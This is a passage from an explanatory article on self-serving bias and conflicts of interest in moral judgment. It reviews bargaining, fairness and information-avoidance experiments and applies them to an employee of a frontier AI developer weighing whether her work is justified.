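# Self-serving bias and conflicts of interest in judging one's own moral choices

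## What does it mean to be biased about one's own moral choices?

A self-serving bias is a systematic tendency to reach conclusions that benefit oneself. It can distort estimates of fact, such as how much a court will award in a lawsuit, and moral judgments, such as what counts as fair pay or whether one's own job does more good than harm. People who show the bias often sincerely believe their conclusions. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, and economists and legal scholars later began studying it because it helps explain why some disputes end in court when both sides would do better to settle.

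In 1979, the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis published one of the plainest demonstrations of self-serving bias. They told some participants that they had worked ten hours while another participant had worked seven, and told others the reverse. The seven-hour worker had received $25, and participants were asked how much the ten-hour worker should get. Participants who were told they had worked ten hours thought they deserved $35.24 on average. When the other person had worked ten hours, the average answer was $30.29. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) explain in *Creating Convergence* that this $4.95 difference was the evidence for a self-serving bias in perceptions of fairness.

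Pay of $25 for seven hours is about $3.57 an hour. Ten hours at that rate comes to $35.71, so people who had worked longer asked for almost exactly proportional pay. The other obvious standard is equal pay, $25 each. The midpoint between the two is $30.36, within a few cents of what people thought fair for somebody else. The averages don't show whether most participants split the difference or about half chose each standard. Either way, participants gave equality some weight when the extra money would go to another person and almost none when it would go to themselves.

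This result could arise even if every participant gave a reasonable answer. Someone who asked for $35 may have believed in proportional pay, and might have said the same about a stranger. The bias appears only in a comparison of the two groups. Outside a laboratory there is usually just one person's answer and no comparison group, so the bias is harder to detect.

Babcock and colleagues define a bias as a pattern of judgment that systematically departs from some normative rule, meaning a rule about how one ought to judge. Although no agreed rule sets the right wage for ten hours of an experimenter's task, the participants broke a rule of consistency, which is that the fair payment should not depend on whether the person answering worked those hours.

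The same bias can affect what people report seeing. In 1951 Dartmouth and Princeton played a rough football game in which Princeton's star quarterback suffered a broken nose and a concussion, and a Dartmouth player broke a leg. The psychologists Albert Hastorf of Dartmouth and Hadley Cantril of Princeton then showed the same film of the game to students from each university and asked them to note every infraction. According to *No Such "Thing" as a "Game"* (2024), an account from Rauner Library, Dartmouth's own archive, the Dartmouth students saw about four infractions by each team. The Princeton students also saw about four by their own side, but nearly ten by Dartmouth. The gap does not show which group misjudged Dartmouth's conduct. Loyalty to a team was enough to produce it, even though no one stood to gain money.

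### Self-serving bias, motivated reasoning and conflict of interest

Psychologists also use "self-serving bias" for the habit of taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure, as when a student puts a good grade down to talent and a bad one down to the teacher. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) pooled 266 studies of this habit. Economists use the term more broadly. Gallice, for example, includes inflated views of one's own merits, favourable readings of information and biased judgments about fairness. The relevant sense here is the one Messick and Sentis measured, a tendency to lean towards the answer that benefits oneself when judging what is fair or right.

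Motivated reasoning is thinking in which the wish for a conclusion shapes how a person seeks and weighs evidence. In the best-known account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they find one, but their search is biased. Someone who wants to believe they will succeed academically may recall past successes more readily than failures, without noticing that their memory also contains evidence for the opposite conclusion. Still, people often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong.

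Self-serving bias is a pattern in people's judgments, and motivated reasoning is one possible cause of it. Kunda concedes that critics in the 1970s seriously weakened the motivational explanation by showing that every experiment then offered in its support could be explained without motivation. People might have reached flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. The same difficulty arises when judging someone's career. An engineer may think her employer does good because she works there, or she may work there because she already thought so, and her opinion today would sound the same in both cases.

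A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest pulls against a judgment that a person has a duty to make well, whether or not the person's thinking is actually biased. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, defines it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest is the patient's welfare. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues, and the report treats most of these as legitimate within limits. It attributes the focus of conflict rules on money to the fact that financial interests are easier to identify and count than the others, though not necessarily more corrupting.

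On this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not the interest influences anyone. A doctor who takes a drug company's fees but prescribes just as she would have without them has a conflict of interest and no bias. The students watching the football film were biased but had no professional duty for the bias to compromise. The National Academies' committee observed that physicians sometimes take offence when someone points out a conflict, because they hear an accusation. It answered that the finding is about the situation, not the professional's character.

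### Bias, lying, selfishness and error

Suppose a surgeon earns more from operating than from waiting and recommends an operation the patient does not need. The recommendation could have several quite different explanations.

A surgeon who is paid per operation may know that an operation is pointless and say otherwise, in which case he is lying. He may admit to himself that it is pointless and go ahead for the fee, perhaps without telling the patient anything false. He is then knowingly acting out of self-interest, and his beliefs are accurate. Or he may have misread the scan in a way that he would also have misread it on a flat salary, in which case he is mistaken, but not because of his income. In self-serving bias, the scan looks more worrying to him than it would have on a salary, and he believes what he tells the patient.

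A judgment is therefore biased, rather than simply mistaken, if it would change when the person's stake changed and everything else stayed the same. Messick and Sentis could test for this because they decided who had worked ten hours. Neither the surgeon nor his patient can run such a test, and a biased judgment may feel the same as an honest mistake to the person making it.

Accusing a biased person of lying is unjust, and it is also likely to fail, since he can examine his conscience and find no lie. The management scholar Sunita Sah has written about how conflicts of interest lead good people to cross ethical lines unintentionally. Sah (2017), *Policy solutions to conflicts of interest*, describes advisers who accept such conflicts "while vehemently believing that they remain unbiased". Real cases may mix bias and dishonesty. A person can begin by deliberately shading the truth a little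 and come to believe his own version, or can half-notice a doubt and decline to pursue it.

### Why judgments about one's own life are vulnerable

Several features of moral questions about one's own conduct leave room for this kind of bias. One is that the standard is vague. Even with hours, which are easy to count, two reasonable payment rules produced answers more than ten dollars apart. In-Mind's *Fairness Judgments* describes a slightly harder case, in which one employee works forty hours a week and another works twenty but carries far more responsibility. People in such situations tend to overestimate their own contribution and underestimate the other person's. If Kunda is right that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, a vague standard should let them believe more of what they want, because it makes more conclusions justifiable. "Do more good than harm with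 your career" leaves far more to interpret than "Do not take bribes."

The facts are often uncertain as well. Whether a job is justified depends on what would have happened if somebody else had taken it, or if nobody had, and no one can observe that.

People also get no verdict on whether they judged their own moral choices correctly. In the negotiation experiments that Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, bargainers skewed their estimates in their own favor even when predicting a sum that a judge had already set, so their errors could be discovered. Litigants also eventually learn what the court decides. But Babcock and colleagues doubted that experience would cure their bias, since a disappointed litigant can always blame the judge and would probably have to lose many times before he suspected his own judgment. A person who wonders whether her career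 has been good for the world has even less chance to correct herself, because she never receives a ruling.

Finally, the judge and the beneficiary are the same person. Immanuel Kant compared conscience to a court inside the mind, in which one person acts as accuser, judge and, through self-love, counsel for the defence. Adam Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that "it is so disagreeable to think ill of ourselves" that we often deliberately turn away from whatever might lead us to do so. He thought looking took as much boldness as a surgeon needs to operate on his own body with a steady hand.

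A Roman imperial decree of 376 forbade anyone to decide his own case, and in the seventeenth century the English jurist Edward Coke turned the idea into the maxim now known as *nemo iudex in causa sua*, no one may be a judge in their own cause. English courts have applied it strictly. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords held that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, should not have heard a case involving a canal company in which he owned shares, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. Much like the medical definition of a conflict of interest, the rule depends on the judge's position rather than his motives.

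James Madison argued in *The Federalist 10* (1787) that no one should judge his own cause because his interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably ..." He treated bias as certain and corruption as only likely. The experiments can't support "certainly," because they establish average tendencies and can't predict with certainty what any given person will do. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has called the maxim as a whole "an exaggerated and misleading half-truth".

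Madison saw that the rule has limits. Legislators vote on taxes they will pay and on debts they owe or are owed, and there is no impartial body to take over. He concluded that one cannot remove the causes of the problem and has to control its effects. Individuals are in much the same position when they judge their own lives. Lord Cottenham could have let another judge hear the case, but a person deciding whether to keep a job can ask for advice and still has to make the decision herself.

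### The case of the AI employee

One such person is a well-paid employee of a frontier AI developer, a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI that builds the most capable AI models. Many AI researchers, including some at these companies, think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The employee has read their arguments, takes them seriously, and asks herself whether she is justified in doing the work.

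People in her position usually give one or more of three answers. The first, the replaceability argument, is that her work does little harm because the company would hire someone else to do much the same if she left. The second, the argument from influence, is that a careful person on the inside can make the company's models and decisions safer. The third, the donation argument, is that the good she can do by giving away much of her pay outweighs any harm her work does.

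Her situation has all the features described above. The standard is vague, and each answer depends on what would have happened without her: what the rival candidate would have done, what the company would have decided, and which causes would have gone unfunded. She also has an interest in the result, because her income depends on staying, and part of it may come as company shares, which are sometimes worth a great deal. Her friendships and professional standing may depend on staying too. No regulator or professional body has appointed her to rule on the question, so her conflict of interest is looser than a doctor's. But if the risk is real, it falls mostly on people who had no say in it, and that seems enough to give her a duty to judge it well.

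Experiments have found that a stake can bias a judgment of fairness, but neither the wage study nor the football study tested anyone like her. The claim that her shares bias her view of her job is an inference from that finding, and it could be wrong in her case. Her three answers may even be correct. A stake in a conclusion is not evidence that the conclusion is false, and she could fairly ask critics to examine her reasons and leave her salary out of it.

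The National Academies' committee considered a similar request from doctors who wanted others to judge them by their decisions, not their finances. It replied that most of the people affected cannot assess the decisions, that those who can may be able to do so only after the harm is done, and that many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side. The first point has little force when the employee is examining her own reasons, because she can assess them better than most outsiders can, but the other two apply to her fully.

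## Does having a stake change what people think is fair?

Messick and Sentis's participants answered a questionnaire about imagined work and pay. People may answer carelessly when no money is at stake, so other researchers have used real payments. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes an early example, a 1974 experiment by Van Avermaet. Participants filled in questionnaires for 45 or 90 minutes, completed three or six sections, and were told that someone else had worked on the same task. Van Avermaet then gave each of them $7 in change and an envelope addressed to the other person, and asked them to take their share and send on the rest.

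Participants who had done twice as much as the other person, in both time and sections, kept $4.68 on average, almost exactly the $4.67 that proportional pay would have given them. Those who had done half as much kept $3.33, close to an equal split, rather than the $2.33 that proportional pay would have given them. People again favoured whichever rule, proportional or equal pay, gave them more, this time with cash. But the instructions never mentioned fairness, so some participants may have kept more than they thought was fair.

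Thompson and Loewenstein directly asked people who were about to bargain what they thought was fair. They paired 42 business students, with one playing the union and the other the management of a small steel firm, and gave both the same five-page description of the dispute. Each student first wrote down privately what wage a neutral third party would consider fair. The union side's average was $10.61 and the management side's was $10.46. The pairs then exchanged written offers, with each exchange counting as a day. If they had no deal after two days, a strike began that cost both sides money.

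Under the rules of the exercise, the fifteen-cent difference was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. The average strike lasted 7.4 days, and a strike that long cost the union about $640,000 and management nearly $1.6 million. On these averages, either side would have done better to accept the other's idea of a fair wage on the first day. Strikes were about 1.4 days longer for every extra ten cents of disagreement about the fair wage, and this disagreement accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in strike length.

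Thompson and Loewenstein then ran a similar dispute over teachers' salaries with 180 people. Half the pairs stated a fair salary before bargaining, and the two sides' figures differed by $355. The other half stated it afterwards, and their figures differed by $170, so bargaining seems to have narrowed the gap without closing it. Some pairs also received a sheet of background events, which a separate group of readers had judged neutral overall. These pairs settled on the obvious midpoint of $25,000 only 22% of the time, compared with 43% for pairs who had only the numbers, but their strikes were no longer.

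### The accident case

Much of the later evidence comes from one lawsuit. George Loewenstein and Linda Babcock, economists at Carnegie Mellon University, the law professor Samuel Issacharoff and the economist Colin Camerer developed it from a real Texas case. A car hit a motorcycle from behind at a junction with poor sight lines, and the motorcyclist is suing the driver for $100,000. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), who reused the file in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, describe it as legally simple and factually ambiguous. The driver admits to drinking earlier that day, but the evidence on whether he was impaired conflicts. No witness saw the collision, and the motorcyclist's claim for pain and suffering looks high given his medical records. If he was more negligent than the driver, he gets nothing.

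The experiment runs as follows:

1. The researchers assign one person to be the plaintiff (the motorcyclist) and the other the defendant (the driver). Both read the same 27 pages and know that the other has read them too.
2. Each privately guesses how much a judge, working from the same pages, awarded the plaintiff. A guess within $5,000 of the true figure earns a small bonus.
3. Each privately states what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement.
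4. They bargain for up to thirty minutes. Every five minutes both submit a sealed offer. If the offers overlap, the case settles at the midpoint, and if not, each side pays $5,000 in legal fees and they carry on.
5. If the sixth round of offers fails, the judge's award of $30,560 takes effect, and each side has by then run up $25,000 in fees.

Suppose the plaintiff and defendant agree on $40,000 after fifteen minutes. Two rounds have failed by then, so each owes $10,000 in fees. The plaintiff ends up with $30,000, and the defendant, who started with $100,000, ends up with $50,000. If they never agree, each pays $25,000 in fees. The plaintiff gets $30,560 before fees and keeps $5,560, while the defendant keeps $44,440. In the 1995 version, every $10,000 was worth one real dollar, so the plaintiff would get $3 and the defendant $5 from the settlement, compared with 56 cents and $4.44 if they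 never agreed.

The guesses matter because they affect whether any settlement would suit both sides. If both expect the judge to award $30,560, any immediate settlement between $5,560 and $55,560 leaves both better off than an impasse. That range shrinks as the plaintiff's guess rises above the defendant's, and disappears at a gap of $50,000. It also shrinks with every failed round, because settling then saves less in fees. By the fourth round, no settlement suits both sides if their guesses are $20,000 apart, assuming they care only about money and stick to their guesses.

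Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, gave the case to 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. According to Stark and Milyavsky, the plaintiffs guessed an award $14,527 higher than the defendants did and put the fair settlement $17,709 higher. The actual award was $30,560. Pairs whose figures were further apart bargained longer and were more likely to end in impasse. Stark and Milyavsky add that the "judge" who set the award was an expert in civil litigation who had read the file. This makes little difference to the result, which depends on the gap between the two sides.

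Participants probably meant what they wrote. Their figures were private, so exaggeration could not help them in the bargaining, and an exaggerated guess put their bonus at risk. The bonus was only a dollar in the 1995 version, but Engel and Glöckner (cited by Stark and Milyavsky) later offered students 100 euros for correctly predicting the ruling in a simulated criminal case, and the students' predictions still favoured the side they had been assigned.

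### Learning one's role before or after reading

The 1993 result did not show that the figures people named caused the impasses. A stubborn person might both name an extreme figure and refuse to settle, so the figure could predict an impasse without causing it. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) addressed this by varying only when people learned their roles. In 47 pairs, both people knew from the start whether they were plaintiff or defendant. In another 47, they learned their roles just before bargaining, after reading the file, guessing the award and stating a fair settlement.

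*Blind Spots* (Konow, 2005) reports the results as shares of the $100,000. The figures below are the same results in dollars paid to the plaintiff.

| | Knew role before reading | Learned role after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fair settlement, plaintiffs' average | $40,700 | $24,700 |
| Fair settlement, defendants' average | $20,900 | $31,000 |
| Gap | $19,800 | –$6,300 |
| Guess of the award, plaintiffs' average | $42,500 | $29,300 |
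| Guess of the award, defendants' average | $23,900 | $36,200 |
| Gap | $18,600 | –$6,900 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 28% | 6% |

Plaintiffs and defendants who knew their roles while reading the case file differed by nearly $20,000 on what was fair, and they reached an impasse more than four times as often as those who learned their roles later. The people in the right-hand column gave their figures before learning their roles, so the small gaps between the two sides there, which run opposite to self-serving bias, can only be chance. Their guesses of the award averaged about $33,000, close to the actual amount. Reading the file as a plaintiff raised the guess by about $10,000, and reading it as a defendant lowered it by about $9,000.

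The economist David Autor also points out, in his MIT lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), that once the analysis accounts for how far apart each pair's figures were, it no longer seems to matter when participants learned their role. This is what one would expect if knowing the role causes impasse by making the two sides' judgments diverge.

Once bargaining began, the late-role group had just as much money at stake, but they had already made up their minds about the case, and most of them settled. This suggests that a stake biases people mostly while they are taking in the evidence. If the same is true of careers, someone who weighed the arguments about an industry before being offered a job in it is less likely to be biased than someone who first read them as an employee. But a half-hour experiment is weak evidence about careers, and few people can say exactly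 when they formed an opinion.

The stakes were also small, at $10 a pair. Konow collects evidence from simpler bargaining games that the size of the stakes matters less than one might think. In one game, a person proposes how to split a sum, and another accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Proposers asked for 57% of the money when the sum was $10 and 56% when it was $100. However, these results measure what people claim, which may not match what they believe is fair, and $100 is still tiny next to a salary.

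### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

The same group of researchers tried to reduce the bias by telling some participants about it before the bargaining, in experiments that Babcock and Loewenstein review. This changed neither the size of the bias nor the number of settlements. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think themselves immune. Psychologists call this tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself the bias blind spot. Konow reports that asking people to write an essay arguing the other side's case did not help either.

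A short written exercise did help. In a 1997 study, Babcock and colleagues paired up 98 MBA students from Chicago and Pennsylvania, who played for points towards a course grade. After reading the file, the students in 23 of the 49 pairs received a note warning them that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the ruling. The note asked them to list those weaknesses, and their opponents never saw the lists.

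Of the 26 pairs who did not get the note, 35% failed to settle, compared with 4% (one pair) of those who did. The average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guess of the award was $21,783 without the note and $4,676 with it, and a pair's combined legal fees were $27,308 without it and $13,478 with it. Across the whole experiment, the guesses differed by $6,562 among pairs who settled and by $41,800 among pairs who did not.

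The reason it worked is less clear. The note, which Stark and Milyavsky quote in full, began by telling participants that in earlier runs plaintiffs' figures were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', and that pairs with a wide gap were much less likely to settle. It also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and defendants that they are often higher. Participants could have followed these hints without thinking about the case. Information alone had failed earlier, which suggests that the list helped, but no group in the 1997 experiment wrote a list without also reading the warnings.

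Stark and Milyavsky tested a version of the note without the $20,000 sentence on 468 law students from twelve American law schools. Each student acted as a lawyer for one side, but did not bargain. The sums were 50% larger than in the original study, with a claim of $150,000 and an award of $45,840, and the best guesses won gift cards worth up to $100. Students also said what they themselves would consider a fair amount "irrespective of the judge's award", whereas those in the original study said what a neutral third party would consider fair.

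Students who did not list weaknesses differed by $8,172 in their guesses of the award, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance, and by $16,351 in what they thought fair. Listing weaknesses removed the gap in the guesses but barely reduced the gap in fairness, which was still $15,684. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the exercise on a moral question about her own life, where she has to judge what is fair and there is no ruling to predict.

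Stark and Milyavsky gave the students a questionnaire on how strongly they prefer a definite answer to an ambiguous one, and those with a stronger preference showed more bias. Only the lowest-scoring 11% or so showed no reliable bias in their judgments of fairness. The list worked about as well for students at both ends of the scale. It may work less well outside the classroom. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of practising lawyers and their real cases that could not reproduce the 1997 result.

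### Teachers' unions and school boards

When American school districts negotiate teachers' pay, both sides point to what similar districts nearby are paying. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, tested for self-serving bias by examining whether the two sides choose the same districts for comparison. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, Babcock and Loewenstein wrote to all the school board presidents and teachers' union heads in Pennsylvania and asked them for a fair list of comparable districts.

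The districts on the unions' lists paid higher average salaries than those on the boards' lists. According to Konow, the gap between the lists was wider where salaries in the neighbouring districts varied more, which gave each side more to choose from, and districts with a wider gap were much more likely to have had strikes in the past. So experienced negotiators who knew the subject well favoured their own side, as students did in the laboratory.

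This is weaker evidence about cause and effect. Autor lists several doubts, including that the answers may have been strategic. A union president who has spent years citing the richest district in the county may also cite it in a survey, out of habit or caution, whatever he privately thinks. Mutual dislike between the two sides could also lead to both more strikes and less agreement about everything else. And because the strikes happened before the survey, a bitter strike may have made the two sides' lists differ, rather than differing lists leading to strikes.

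Konow describes a survey with a similar result and a similar weakness. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had asked a random sample of people in Toronto and Vancouver whether various business practices were fair. Gorman and Kehr later put 22 of the questions to business executives. On 82% of them, the share of executives who called the practice unfair differed significantly from the public's, always in the firm's favor. The executives' position may have biased them, but they may also have known more about how firms work, or have gone into business because they already thought well of it. Only an experiment that assigns people their roles, as the accident case does, can separate these explanations.

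### Replications

The role-timing experiment is the best evidence that a stake changes judgments of fairness. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated it in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Participants who knew their role before they studied the case again settled less often than those who learned it afterwards, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995. Hippel and Hoeppner also used a Bayesian analysis to update the credibility of rival hypotheses based on how well each fit the new data. The hypothesis of no effect received most of the credibility.

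Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless call the replication successful, which is less at odds with the Bayesian result than it sounds. They attribute that result to the smaller size of the effect. If the 1995 result leads one to expect a large difference and the new data show a small one, "no difference" can easily be the closer fit. They also found that knowing one's role had its effect entirely by changing how participants weighed the legal arguments in their own favour, as the original researchers proposed. The direction of the effect has held, but the true effect on settlement is probably a good deal smaller than the 1995 contrast of 28% against 6%.

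Gächter and Riedl, whose 2001 experiment Konow reanalyses, found an even smaller effect. They told pairs of participants to imagine themselves as department heads, and said that in the past the head who did better on a general knowledge quiz had earned twice as much as the other. The participants then took the quiz and bargained over about $18. Among pairs who gave their opinions after learning who had won, winners thought a fair share for the winner was 64.0% and losers thought it was 61.6%, a small gap that was not statistically significant. These pairs were also no more likely to fail to agree than pairs who had given their opinions before the quiz (16% against 23%).

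Konow suggests two reasons for the difference. The accident file gave people 27 pages of facts to select from and interpret, while the quiz gave them almost none. Gächter and Riedl's instructions also supplied a standard, two to one, which even the losers mostly accepted. If he is right, the bias depends heavily on how much room a question leaves for interpretation, and questions about one's own career leave a lot.

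### Disinterested spectators as a benchmark

All these experiments measure bias as the gap between two interested parties' judgments. As with the Dartmouth and Princeton students, researchers can tell from the gap that somebody is biased, but not who. To find out, they need to compare both parties with people who know the facts and have nothing to gain.

Konow used such spectators in an experiment published in 2000. Pairs of participants prepared letters for a mass mailing, and the 50 cents they earned for each letter went into a joint pot. The pot was then divided either by one of the two or by a spectator who was paid a fixed fee. The spectators followed each worker's contribution closely, giving 49.4% of the money to a group of workers who had produced 49.1% of it. The participants who divided their own pot had produced 51.6% on average and kept 64.4%. The spectators' decisions also varied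 much less.

In another version, everyone prepared the same number of letters, but Konow arbitrarily credited them at different rates, for example 75 cents for one person and 25 cents for the other. The person who divided the pot always had the higher rate. Of the spectators, 87% split the money exactly in half, while the people with a stake kept 59.2% for themselves. Konow then unexpectedly asked the people with a stake to divide the earnings of two strangers who had been credited at the same unequal rates. They now had nothing to gain, so if they had known all along that half was fair, they should have given each stranger half. Instead they gave 55.8% to the stranger with the higher rate.

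Konow estimates that about 60% of the excess people took for themselves arose because they had persuaded themselves it was fair, and the other 40% was plain selfishness. The exact split is uncertain. The 60% could be too high, because someone who has just favoured the higher rate in his own case might favour it again to avoid looking inconsistent. Konow thinks it is too low, partly because the task was so simple that it offered few facts to twist. Either way, the experiment separates knowing selfishness from sincere bias, which look the same to an observer.

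In *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, Dezső and Loewenstein (2019) had spectators judge both sides of a dispute. Two participants each completed a simple image-labelling task, and a coin toss decided who was paid. In some pairs, one toss decided both outcomes, so one person won at the other's expense. In other pairs, each person had a separate toss, so one person's win did not cause the other's loss. The pairs then took a quiz, pooled their earnings from it and bargained over the total. Before bargaining, each person stated what share would be fair, with a reward for matching the answers that neutral spectators had given about the same situation two months earlier.

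Pairs who had shared a single toss settled less often. The losers thought they deserved some compensation for their bad luck, while the winners thought the past was irrelevant. The spectators sided with the losers and thought they should receive even more than they had asked for, so the winners' figures were further from the spectators' than the losers' were. In that dispute, a mediator who split the difference would have given the losers less than the spectators thought fair. When the tosses were separate, the winners' figures matched the spectators', and the losers asked for more than the spectators thought fair.

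## How can a stake bend a judgment without the judge noticing?

If some of Konow's participants really came to believe that a higher rate per letter justified a larger share, their thinking changed between reading the instructions and dividing the money. Experimenters have found that a stake can change how hard people test evidence, what they choose to find out, which principle they apply, and what they believe about the person who loses by their decision.

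### Checking unwelcome evidence harder

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked students to test themselves for an enzyme deficiency by dipping a strip of paper in their saliva. Ditto and Lopez had invented the deficiency, and the strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. Some students believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Among those who got the bad news, 52% ran some extra check, such as dipping the strip again, compared with 18% of those who got the good news.

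Every one of these students could defend what he did. Repeating a worrying test is sensible, and few people repeat a reassuring one. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich says that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome conclusion, but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. Both questions are reasonable, but someone who switches between them will end up with more welcome conclusions than the evidence supports, without ever having accepted a bad argument.

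In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, the economist Matthew Rabin (1995) reviewed this research and remarked on how few experiments dealt with moral beliefs in particular. He pointed to the accident case as one of the exceptions. Konow's *Fair Shares* (2000) reports that plaintiffs and defendants in that case, who had read identical files, recalled more arguments for their own side and gave those arguments more weight.

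### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid evidence altogether. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this by offering people a choice between two options. Option A paid the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, while option B paid each of them $5. When participants could see all four payoffs, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would gain four.

In another version, participants could see only their own payoffs, which were still $6 for A and $5 for B. A coin toss had decided whether the stranger's payoffs were the ones above or the reverse, so A might be best for both of them. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half did not. Among those whose payoffs did conflict with the stranger's, the share choosing B fell to 37%.

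Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, break this figure down. Of the participants who clicked and discovered a conflict, 75% chose B, almost exactly the share in the open version. None of those who did not click chose B, so the whole fall came from people who had not looked. Dana, Weber and Kuang, in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), concluded that much of the generosity people show in experiments does not come from a preference for fair outcomes. Researchers now use "moral wiggle room", from their title, to mean ambiguity or missing information that lets people act selfishly while feeling fair.

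Larson and Capra suspected more ordinary explanations: clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. So they replaced the button with two folders, one marked as revealing the stranger's payoffs and the other as hiding them, and participants had to open one. Nobody, including the experimenters, could tell who had chosen what. Generous choices fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% of participants opened the folder that kept them ignorant. These percentages are rough because only 27 people were choosing.

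*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments built on the same design. The analysis found that 40% of participants avoided learning the consequences of their choices. Vu's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that 55% of choices were generous when people knew the consequences and 39% when they could choose not to know. The effect is real but less than half the size that Dana and colleagues reported. According to Medical Xpress (2023), every study took place online or in a laboratory in the United States or Western Europe.

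People may also fail to click through inattention. To check this, Vu's team compared people who did click with people who were given the same information without asking for it, and found that those who clicked were seven percentage points more generous. If inattention alone had decided who clicked, the two groups would have behaved alike, so some of those who stayed ignorant were probably avoiding a reason to be generous. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, the team accepts that others may have had no motive for not clicking.

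Someone who declines to press a button for more information knows that she has declined, but she may not notice why, or that not asking was itself a choice. Rabin quotes the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who compared this manoeuvre to Congress stopping its official clock when members want to go on past a deadline, so that they keep the rule but it doesn't apply.

### Choosing the principle, or the odds, that suit

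Even people who know all the facts have to decide what the facts imply. Konow's letter-stuffing experiment shows how they can do this. In *Fair Shares* he explains it with a theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with their desires or actions. A person dividing money chooses both how much to take (*y*) and how much to believe it is fair to take (*f*), so as to maximise

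*v*(*y*) − *φ*(*y* − *f*) − *c*(*f* − *h*)

Here *v* is the pleasure of the money; *φ* is the discomfort of taking more than *f*, the share one believes is fair; and *c* is the difficulty of believing in an *f* other than *h*, the share one would call fair with nothing at stake. That difficulty includes the effort of finding an argument. A person can reduce the discomfort by taking less or by raising *f*, and which she does depends on how easily she can convince herself that a larger share is fair.

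In one version of Konow's experiment, 36 participants first divided money that they and a partner had earned, then divided the earnings of two strangers. The choices of 31 fitted his theory. By his percentages, 14 of those 31 were fair both times. Five took more than half for themselves and then split the strangers' money equally, so they apparently knew what was fair and ignored it. Nine gave the stranger with the higher pay rate the same oversized share they had taken themselves, as though they believed it was fair. The other three did some of each. The instructions had stated that the difference in pay rates was arbitrary, yet one of the nine wrote afterwards, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason."

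In *Do I Really Want to Know?* (2011), Astrid Matthey and Tobias Regner found that choices in a game about other people's payoffs were also consistent with cognitive dissonance, and that each person's choices were related to indicators of how much dissonance they felt.

Uncertainty also gives people room to judge in their own favor. Most people prefer a fifty-fifty bet to one with unknown odds, but Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, found that this preference reverses when ambiguity provides an excuse. Their participants chose between a fairly equal split and a less generous option that left the other person's payment to a lottery. The lottery had either a known chance of one half or unknown odds, though the distribution of outcomes was the same in both cases. When the odds were unknown, participants chose the unfair option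 more often and estimated that the other person would get more from it. An earlier version of the work, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (Haisley and Weber, 2005), reports that these favorable estimates persisted even when participants were paid for accuracy.

Participants were wary of unknown odds until those odds became useful to them. The effect vanished when they had to stick to the attitude towards ambiguity that they had formed earlier, before they had any reason to favour one attitude over another.

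Known risks can also serve as excuses. Christine Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, asked participants to value risky payments to themselves and to a charity. When they were not choosing between their own money and the charity's, they treated the two kinds of risk almost identically. When they had to choose, they became more wary of risks to the charity's payment and less wary of risks to their own. Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, compared known odds (risk) with unknown odds (ambiguity) and found that people used the two about equally as excuses not to give. This qualifies Haisley and Weber's result, since unknown odds may work no better as an excuse than known ones.

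The AI employee's three answers all depend on probabilities that nobody can state. These experiments are a reason for her to check whether she would accept the same estimates if they counted against her.

### Believing worse of the person who loses

It is easier to take from someone who deserves it. *Conveniently Upset* (2015), by Rafael Di Tella, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and two colleagues, reports an experiment in Argentina that tested whether people adjust their opinion of others to make taking easier. Two participants earned equal numbers of tokens, and chance then made one the allocator, who could take some of the other's tokens. Meanwhile, the other participant decided how the pair would sell their tokens for cash. He could get a good price for both of them, or accept a worse price in return for a private side payment, a small act of corruption at the allocator's expense.

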